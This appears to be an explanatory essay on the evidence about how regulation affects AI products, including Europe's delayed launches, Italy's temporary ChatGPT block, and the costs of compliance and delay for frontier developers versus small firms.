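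Developers have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after a privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU some models that can process images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases show that regulation can deprive Europeans of products available elsewhere. But the main disputes were over the use of personal data, so the cases provide little evidence about the effects of safety tests.

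In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy began using tools that bypass such blocks. A sudden ban can therefore reduce output at first, but users adapt quickly if they can get around it. This finding doesn't measure the effect of requiring a safety plan or an incident report, since neither takes a product away from its users.

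### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

The best-supported argument against regulation is that it harms small companies, but this argument applies least to the current frontier laws. The app developers in Google's store were often individuals or tiny firms, and a legal bill could make an app no longer worth keeping. A new competitor at the AI frontier needs billions of dollars for chips, so the cost of publishing a safety plan is unlikely to stop it.

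Small companies could still be harmed indirectly. Many of them build products on a frontier model, and they lose if its developer delays a release or passes on its costs. They may also benefit, because the European rules require developers to tell such companies what a model can and can't do. The evidence on investors may apply here too, because a young company's value depends partly on what it would earn, or what a buyer would pay for it, once it is large enough for the rules to cover it.

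For the largest developers, delays probably matter more than compliance costs. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a one-month delay puts off $1 billion in sales, which is 100 times the $10 million compliance cost in the example. The delay also gives rivals a chance to catch up, unless the same rule delays them too.

A developer can't avoid the GDPR or the AI Act by moving its headquarters abroad, because both laws cover foreign companies that serve the European market. It would have to stop selling in Europe, which is a serious step for a company with many European customers, but not for one that mainly uses its models internally.

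The studies also measure lost innovation better than prevented harm. Janßen and colleagues can estimate the value of the missing apps but not of the privacy people gained, and the French estimate leaves out the benefits to workers. Grennan and Town come closest to measuring both, and they conclude that the benefits of strict testing outweighed the losses. None of these studies deals with a product that could cause a global catastrophe. For such a product, even a small reduction in risk might justify a loss of innovation that would be far too large to accept for better app privacy. A rule that only produces paperwork would not justify even a small loss, so each rule still has to be judged on whether it reduces the risk.

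AI regulation doesn't currently work like drug approval, though some critics write as if it did. The evidence from medical devices would become much more relevant if governments began to require approval before release. A regulator could then draw on that evidence and publish its tests in advance, so that the first developer to reach a new level of capability doesn't have to wait while officials decide what to ask for. It could also ease the rules for older kinds of model once their dangers are well understood, and keep the longest reviews for models that can do something new and dangerous.
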